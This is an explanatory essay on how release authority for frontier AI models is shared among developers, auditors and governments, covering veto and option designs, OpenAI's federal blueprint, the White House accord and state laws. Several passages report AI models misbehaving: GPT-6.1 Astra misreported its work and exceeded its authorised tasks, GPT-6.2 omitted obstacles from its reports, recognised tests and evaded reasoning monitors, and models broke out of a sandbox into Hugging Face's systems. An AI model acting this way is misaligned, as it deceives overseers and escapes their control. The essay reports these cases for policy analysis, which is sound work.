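# Who decides on the release of a frontier AI model: sharing authority between developers, auditors and governments

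## The release decision and two ways of sharing it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Before a company releases a new model, its own staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and its executives then decide whether it is safe enough to release. Outsiders have taken part in the testing for some years, and in 2026 they became more involved in release decisions. In June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited a new model to customers whom officials had cleared, and in September six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors.

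People now disagree about how the company and outsiders should share the release decision. Some want outsiders to test the model and advise the company, which then decides. Others want an auditor or a government agency to be able to stop a release, but they disagree about what should happen if the auditor or agency has not decided in time.

### What a developer decides, and when

Several decisions precede a model's public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. OpenAI currently holds that frontier training should have no live internet access.

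Training can also be a point of decision. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI described them as a goal for AI and conceded that AI is hard to treat as rigorously.

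The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, whether or not the public ever gets it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external release, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first.

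A developer may then choose a limited release, which gives a selected group of outside users access before general release or instead of it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that customers first needed clearance from the US government. In a general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. The model is usually hosted, meaning that it stays on servers the developer controls and users send it requests. If something goes wrong with a hosted model, the developer can add safeguards, cut off particular users or recall the model (withdraw it after release).

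A developer can also release a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' published policies by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps sole, secure control of the weights. A developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them, so a reviewer who objects a week after publication can do little.

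The answer at each of these points can also be a conditional yes. Ziosi and colleagues describe a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses it again. If the risk is still too high, the developer adds more safeguards, halts the deployment or recalls the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives an example. The company concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The policy called for stronger safeguards in response but did not rule out release.

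### Who takes part, and what each of them does

Internal review is the developer's own procedure for deciding whether a model may move to its next stage. A safety team tests the model and writes up the results, more senior reviewers examine them, and someone makes the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides whether to proceed, which includes accepting any remaining risk. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

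Other companies assign the final decision differently. According to the policies that METR compared in December 2025, Cohere's chief executive had delegated it to the chief scientist. At the South Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee made the decision, and at Amazon, senior leadership did. Nine of the twelve policies contained conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, but at each of these companies an internal person or committee applied the conditions.

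The outsiders are mostly specialist testing organisations, auditors and government agencies. In the United States the main agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models within the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing still uses the older name. Public discussion often treats evaluation, audit and sign-off as the same job, which causes much of the confusion about "independent oversight".

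An evaluation tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Testers may count how often the model refuses harmful requests, or try to bypass its safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning, which is called red-teaming. DualChem, a recent evaluation, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and that the models answered most questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Such a result does not automatically lead to a decision. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the report and make the policy decisions.

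An audit is an independent check of the developer as an organisation, covering whether it follows its stated rules and whether its controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that the auditor start with strategic plans, board materials and the company's published safety policy, then compile a register of risks ranked by seriousness. Its sample register includes the risk that a dangerous-capability evaluation misses something important. The auditor therefore checks the testing and need not test the model. The Anthropic policy in METR's comparison, which the company has since rewritten, provided for a roughly yearly outside review of this kind, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. A developer with weak rules could pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model.

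A sign-off is a reviewer's recorded decision that a particular release may go ahead. Access alone does not give an evaluator or auditor this power. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and OpenAI's researchers, and public reports will follow. This access is unusually deep, but ITPro mentions no power over release.

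The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar gap. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as self-regulation built on internal controls and independent audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027. None of the reported milestones requires the auditor's agreement before a release.

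Sharing the testing of a model can lead to sharing the decision to release it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a sequence in which companies share their own test results, independent bodies gradually take over the testing, and regulators could eventually use the results to authorise or withhold deployment. Better tests do not bring about the last step, because it transfers power over deployment from companies to regulators.

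### Vetoes and options

How much power a design gives an outside reviewer depends on what happens if the reviewer does not respond and what effect a refusal has.

In a veto arrangement, the developer cannot release the model until every named reviewer approves, so either refusal or silence blocks release. In an option arrangement, the developer may release the model unless a reviewer uses a right to test, delay, attach conditions, block or recall, on terms set in advance. The difference is clearest when a reviewer is short of staff or undecided, because the developer must wait under a veto, while under an option the reviewer loses its chance to intervene.

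OpenAI's own proposal for federal law is a mild form of option arrangement. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which the company published in June, would strengthen CAISI as the government's main institution for frontier safety and make its evaluation of the most capable models compulsory. But CAISI's task would be "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, so a refusal by CAISI would not stop a release. A developer may also release the model if CAISI misses its deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint. The commentary concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. This seems right, and it would hold for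 any option with a deadline, including one under which a refusal did stop the release. The commentary contrasts the blueprint with a rival framework of that stronger type, in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail.

People use the word "veto" in different ways. Suppose an agency has 30 days to block a release, after which the release may go ahead. Many people would call that a veto, because the agency can issue a binding refusal. Here it counts as an option, because the release may go ahead if the agency does nothing. That default matters more than the choice of word, which can obscure it. The US president's veto generally works in a similar way: while Congress is in session, a bill that the president neither signs nor returns within ten days, excluding Sundays, becomes law.

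"Option" has a second meaning in this debate. Under some designs, the developer has the option of undergoing outside review in return for a benefit, such as eligibility for government contracts. If the reviewer refuses or never answers, the developer goes without the benefit but may still release the model.

The table sets out the main designs, from the least outside power to the most.

| Design | If the outside reviewer is silent | If the outside reviewer refuses | Type |
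|---|---|---|---|
| Developer discretion | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead; the refusal is only advice or criticism | Neither |
| Review in return for a benefit | Release goes ahead without the benefit | Release goes ahead without the benefit | Option held by the developer |
| Compulsory testing without power to block, as in OpenAI's blueprint | Release goes ahead at the deadline | Release goes ahead; the developer receives recommendations | Option held by the reviewer |
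| Power to block before a deadline | Release goes ahead at the deadline | Release stops | Option held by the reviewer |
| Power to recall | The model stays available | The developer must withdraw the model | Option held by the reviewer |
| Compulsory sign-off by an auditor | Release waits | Release stops | Veto |
| Prior government approval | Release waits | Release stops | Veto |

Compulsory sign-off and prior approval have the same answers to both questions, but the reviewer is a private firm under compulsory sign-off and the state under prior approval. A law could also mix designs, for example by giving an agency a short period in which to block a release and a lasting power to recall the model.

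Real arrangements do not always specify whose approval is needed or what official silence means. The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol began as a request, but customers the government had not cleared got no access, so for them silence worked as a veto. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had already shared its plan for the limited release with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called its chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. A developer in that position does not know how many approvals it needs. Altman told his staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, and hoped for a broader release a couple of weeks later.

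The government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models was even less transparent. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not published it by September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, so the public could not check how it dealt with either question.

### An invented case

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. A developer has a new hosted model that has passed internal review, and plans a general release on day 30. On day 24, an outside evaluator reports that the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks failed in 8 of 100 attempts, above the developer's own limit of 5 in 100. The developer disputes the test and says a fix would take six weeks. If work starts at once, the fix will be ready on day 66, which is 36 days after the planned release.

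The limit is realistic. According to METR's comparison, xAI's policy allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in biology and chemistry.

The dispute is also realistic, and it could arise even if the developer is acting in good faith. Results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to make the model fail. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, explains that a model may respond properly to a single harmful request and then give way when a user rephrases it or shifts the context over a long conversation, so an evaluator who holds long conversations can find failures that single questions miss. The two sides may also disagree about which answers would really help an attacker. Chance plays some part too. If the true failure rate were exactly 5 in 100 and the attempts were independent, about one in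 eight batches of 100 attempts would still show 8 or more failures.

On day 24, nobody knows for certain whether the safeguards meet the limit. The developer could release the model on day 30 as planned, open it to a limited group, temporarily switch off some of its cyber abilities, or wait for the fix. Because the model is hosted, the developer could also withdraw it later, though that would not undo an attack already carried out with its help.

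## The view that the developer should decide after outside testing

On this view, the developer in the invented case makes the decision itself on day 30, after outsiders have tested the model and reported their findings. Most releases already work this way by default. OpenAI wants to write this arrangement into federal law, with the large change that the outside test would become compulsory.

### What OpenAI proposes

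In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI conceded that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules for frontier AI and that no single lab should settle the pace of development, but it left each release decision with the developer. These positions are compatible if Congress writes the rules on what a developer must test, disclose and protect, and the developer applies them to a particular model.

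Under the proposal, Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it the money, staff and access to classified computers it needs. CAISI's evaluation before public release would become mandatory for the most capable models only once it had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test the system as customers would get it, including its safeguards, and recommend further safeguards or limits on use. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but it could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

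OpenAI would add other duties to this test. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety rules. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine what a pre-release test can miss, such as highly capable models that a company uses only internally. Companies would have to report serious incidents and would remain liable for severe harms. Federal agencies would not use a frontier system on government devices until it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

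OpenAI gives two main reasons for keeping CAISI in an advisory role. The agency is young, and OpenAI wants it to build expertise and credibility before it takes on more responsibility. OpenAI also prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper", so a developer could share its model with independent researchers and testing firms while CAISI did its own work.

Supporters can also argue that a developer that decides alone is clearly responsible for the result. If an agency approved a model that later helped an attacker, the developer and the agency could each blame the other. The developer also knows the model best. In the invented case, it can choose among several partial releases, which its engineers can design and adjust within days. An agency that first saw the model a month before launch would have much to learn before it could choose equally well.

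The design relies on embarrassment rather than a power to block release. If a developer ignores a damning CAISI finding, its customers, its insurers and Congress will know. However, the developer itself would publish the findings, which may be against it, and OpenAI did not specify whether it must do so before release. If customers learn about a failed safeguard a month after launch, the pressure comes too late to affect the decision. Congress could easily fix this by having CAISI publish its own summary on or before the day of release.

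### How developers review a release

If nobody outside the company can stop a release, someone inside must be able to. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to meet Californian and European rules, staff first test a model with evaluations they can run at scale. The company has chosen in advance which scores would suggest a new tier of risk. Staff then add slower evidence, such as tests by human experts and outside evaluators. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

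The Safety Advisory Group then reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI says the group's recommendations can range from approval to a request for more evaluation or stronger protections. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold.

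OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy. It could also do so under the first version, from 2023. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reported that, under the first version, the chief executive also appointed the group's members for one-year terms and the board could overrule the chief executive.

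The board can therefore halt a release, and one of its committees is responsible for watching for reasons to do so. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee of the board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has addressed their safety concerns. But a release does not require the committee's approval, so the committee has to notice a problem and act before launch.

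In its stage-by-stage safety reviews, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, and later gives more weight to the model's alignment, which means how reliably it does what its developer intends. The company wrote in November 2026 that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations made in these reviews and the board committee "may" oversee them, so some could reach neither body.

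The company can also change the procedure while models are going through it. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

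Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep the decision inside the company. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, staff compiled a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but they did not need approval from either. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, if a model reaches the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, an internal governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release.

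At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive, who is responsible for the company's revenue, also made or shared the final decision on safety unless the board intervened. This conflict of interest is the main weakness of internal review, and a board can correct it only if it knows what is happening.

### What internal audit adds

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they examine cannot filter the results. Banks and listed companies have long had internal audit functions. At the end of 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence that anyone was giving frontier developers this kind of assurance about their governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside checks mostly covered particular model capabilities and information security.

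The paper compares audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. An audit of the model might check whether the dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's actual behavior. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, and the results become outdated quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. An audit of governance covers release gates, how staff can raise concerns, and the controls on overriding a decision. It costs less, and its results stay valid for longer because these arrangements change more slowly than models.

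The governance audit seems more useful for the release decision. An auditor could check how often leadership had rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and whether staff had written the justification for a release before or after the decision. A board member who reads only a summary of each launch would struggle to find out either.

Timing limits what auditors can do. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would typically examine three launches after they had happened. More frequent audits would take more of the safety team's time. In-house auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but outsiders are easier to trust. The paper favours combining a chief audit executive inside the company with outside specialists.

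An internal auditor, even a very good one, makes it harder for management to bypass its own procedure unnoticed but does not decide on releases. The auditor's work helps only if the board is willing to act on what it learns.

### A model held back

The best evidence that internal review can stop a release is OpenAI's announcement on 28 September 2026 that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned an October launch, but that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to the user.

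No agency ordered OpenAI to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company did so because of its own tests, a day before its annual developer conference. An outside test of hacking or weapons knowledge could easily have missed the fault. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

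But OpenAI made the decision under unusual pressure. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a week before the announcement it had said it would pause training its top models on tasks involving external tools. A company in that position is likely to be stricter than usual. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell until a replacement was ready. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release of that replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks later.

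The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, makes the episode harder to interpret. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, which resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

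OpenAI may still have been right to release GPT-6.2. The model may have been much better than the shelved GPT-6.1 at staying within its authorisation, the omissions may have been minor, and OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Outsiders cannot easily tell. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but press reports do not identify them, so outsiders cannot compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on those tests. A published CAISI evaluation of GPT-6.2 would have helped, which is an advantage of OpenAI's blueprint over the present arrangement.

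Developers may withhold more models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some of their companies' unreleased models might never reach the public. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

### A pledge withdrawn

In February 2026, seven months before OpenAI shelved its model, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

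A serious argument for this is that if one company stops and its rivals carry on, the public may get much the same models a few months later from companies that worry less about the danger, while the cautious company loses money and influence. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing a model that presented a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its previous policy ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

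But the argument counts against leaving the decision to developers. It implies that a company's caution depends on its rivals, and every company can cite the others to justify a release. OpenAI was near the front of the field when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that had fallen behind, with a rival about to launch, would find the same decision much harder, and that is when a strict internal review would matter most. Compulsory CAISI evaluation would do little to change these incentives, because the rival could also release its model whatever CAISI found. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic itself proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block deployments.

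### What California and New York require

State law already puts some pressure on developers to keep their word. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers could entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore let companies design their own safety practices but required them to disclose the evidence for public bodies to check.

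Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

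Neither law requires a developer to get an official's approval before releasing a model, or lets an official block the release. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

SB 53 restricts release indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own published framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's framework forbids deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, so deploying one would also break Californian law. A violation would be hard to prove, though, because the company uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It would be easier to prove against a developer with a numerical limit, like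 the 5 in 100 in the invented case, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI promises to publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A company would have to disclose a change like Anthropic's, but the law would not prevent it.

California used older laws when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge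 to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

This suit concerns testing, but it suggests how liability could support the view that developers should decide, because a company that expects to be held liable for harm has a reason to be careful before a release. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the part of OpenAI's blueprint that would attach consequences to the other duties, but objects that OpenAI stated only a principle, not a legal standard. Courts are also slow, and an order issued a year after a release cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

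### Whether the outside test would bind

A hypothetical case illustrates the Institute's objection about CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could evaluate three models in the time companies take to finish six, companies could legally release half of the models without an evaluation once the deadlines had passed.

More staff would not solve the whole problem, because some of the tests do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure the risk that people lose control of a model, or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop these methods later, with the companies whose models it would test. OpenAI also wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do this immediately, but building CAISI would take years, and the Institute worries that in the meantime developers might face neither the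 state rules nor a working federal test.

OpenAI has a good reply to part of this. It proposed to make the test compulsory only once CAISI was ready, and to override state law only once the federal framework was in place. If Congress kept to that order, there would be no gap. The deadline also prevents an understaffed agency from holding up every release by doing nothing. If a developer went ahead after a missed deadline, federal agencies still could not use its model until it had a recognised evaluation, so a company that wanted government customers would have a reason to help CAISI finish.

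This answers the charge that the test would be empty, provided that Congress drafts the deadline carefully. OpenAI's proposal would let developers go ahead if CAISI ran late because of staffing, hardware "or other constraints", which could include delays the developer caused by handing over the model late. The time limit should therefore start only once CAISI has working access. But the reply does not address a completed evaluation that goes against the developer, because even a fully staffed CAISI could only make recommendations.

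### The invented case under this view

Suppose CAISI is the evaluator in the invented case, its deadline is day 30, and it recommends waiting for the fix. The developer's safety reviewers have six days to respond. They can read the eight failures to see whether the answers would have helped an attacker, and repeat the test on a larger scale. In 400 new attempts, they should expect about 20 failures if the true rate is at the limit of 5 in 100, and about 32 if it is 8 in 100. That difference is usually enough to tell the two rates apart, but a larger test will not settle an argument about what counts as a failure.

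If the higher rate is confirmed, a conscientious developer would keep to its limit. It might release the model on day 30 with the disputed cyber abilities switched off, offer those abilities to a small group of security professionals, and open them to everyone on day 66, when the fix is ready. It would publish CAISI's result and its own response. Most customers would get most of the model on time, which is the outcome supporters of this view have in mind.

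Under the same rules, a developer with a rival launching on day 28 could release the whole model on day 30 and publish a statement disputing the test. It might face a penalty in California if its published framework included the limit of 5 in 100, but CAISI could not stop the release. If CAISI had not finished its evaluation by day 30, the developer could release the model without a finding, and the weakness might be discovered only when someone used it.

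## The view that independent auditors should sign off

Supporters of auditor sign-off would bar developers from releasing a model over an evaluator's objection. The developer would still build and test the model and decide whether to seek its release, but could not release it until an independent private auditor agreed. Companies have recently accepted parts of this idea, mainly the auditors and the access they need, but not the power to hold up a release.

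### The case for a private check

The argument starts from corporate accounting, where an outside auditor checks the accounts that managers prepare because managers gain from accounts that look good. The National Law Review, a legal news site, applies the same principle to frontier AI, arguing that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. The principle matters more for AI because developers have technical knowledge that regulators and other outsiders may lack. If management tells a director that a safeguard works, the director has little chance of proving otherwise.

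That is a reason for an outside check, but not necessarily a private one. Supporters can add that a private organisation hires specialists at market salaries and starts work as soon as it has a contract, while a new government function needs legislation and a budget. Anthropic's recent experience gives this some support. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. METR had a head start, though, because it had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year.

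There are also few specialists. METR is one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November, so the two companies already share an evaluator. If every release needed a signature from one of a few such groups, developers could face the queue that supporters of private auditing want to avoid.

A private auditor has less power to abuse than the state. An official who can hold up a release might do so to punish a company over an unrelated dispute. An auditor can withhold a signature, but it does not control the company's export licences or government contracts.

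The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares this concern. It praises the White House accord of September 2026 for letting developers choose auditors who don't need a government license. Cato argues that rules governments write before any harm occurs are often too prescriptive, and that licensing has its own problems. An audit may catch a flawed process early, and if something still goes wrong, courts can use the audit to judge whether the developer was reckless or the best practice of the time had a gap. Cato also expects some enforcement, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, might punish a company that broke a public promise.

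This argument supports audits better than it supports sign-off. If auditors only report, customers and courts can discount a weak report from a lenient one. But if a launch requires the auditor's signature, a company can get its model released by picking a lenient auditor. A sign-off rule therefore needs some limit on the developer's choice. An outside body could assign the auditor, or the rule could require auditors to meet common standards, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set.

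### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement that commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes each layer's wording.

In the first layer, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that also assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent committee of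 the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor and must ensure that the company corrects the problems they find.

Under this wording, the auditor assesses the company's controls, monitoring and detection. The four commitments do not link the assessment to a launch or set how often it must happen.

The accord also leaves open most of what would make an audit credible. The National Law Review notes that it sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no duty to publish the results. It does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they would largely write the standards for their own audits.

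At the follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. According to the White House statement that CNA quoted, they will also form their internal teams by 31 December and announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor their models' alignment. They committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

The auditors could be in place a month before the minimum standards are, so at first each may have little to check against beyond its client's existing rules. Because the standards are internal, two companies could also set different minimums and both pass.

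A company that ignored all this would break no law. The accord imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had previously promised them. It also reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so with the present wording, audits would become compulsory, but a company could still release a model over its auditor's objection.

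### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to give evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records that Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to the same step.

Anthropic has since done much of what it promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. Anthropic may request redactions in a few categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report,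 adds that METR may publicly describe what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

The right to publish makes it much harder for the company to suppress a finding, but not every evaluator has it. Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside assessment, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without permission. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

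In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that reading Anthropic's internal reviews, training documents and incident reports would take most of the six-person team's capacity. This is an outsider's guess about a team that had barely started, but the workload would be a more serious problem if the same six people also had to decide on every launch.

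OpenAI's November agreements with its four outside assessors look like its version of the promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had specified who outside the laboratory could stop anything. The reported terms of OpenAI's agreements do not specify this either.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to make changes, while METR can publish its objections but not enforce them.

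### A yearly audit and a sign-off on one model

A call for "independent audits" can mean a yearly audit of the company's controls or a sign-off on each model, and neither can replace the other. If an auditor finishes a clean report in March and the company releases a new model in June, the report gives some reason to trust the company's testing, but the auditor has never seen the model. An auditor who signed off on a fairly harmless model in June might not notice that the company had stopped recording incidents. The two jobs also need different staffing. A yearly audit is one planned engagement, but if major models come out about every 110 days, sign-off means three or four engagements a year, with dates that change whenever a launch is rescheduled.

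Sign-off also requires a question that an auditor can answer. A private auditor is well placed to judge whether a model's safeguards fail in more than 5 of 100 attempts. It is harder to judge whether the model is safe enough for the public, because that depends on how much risk people should bear in return for the benefits, and it is difficult to see why a private firm should decide that. The case for sign-off is therefore strongest where the standard has already been set by a legislature or a standards body, or at least by the developer in a published policy.

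State bills have given auditors more limited roles. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits. A developer whose model failed certification could still have released it.

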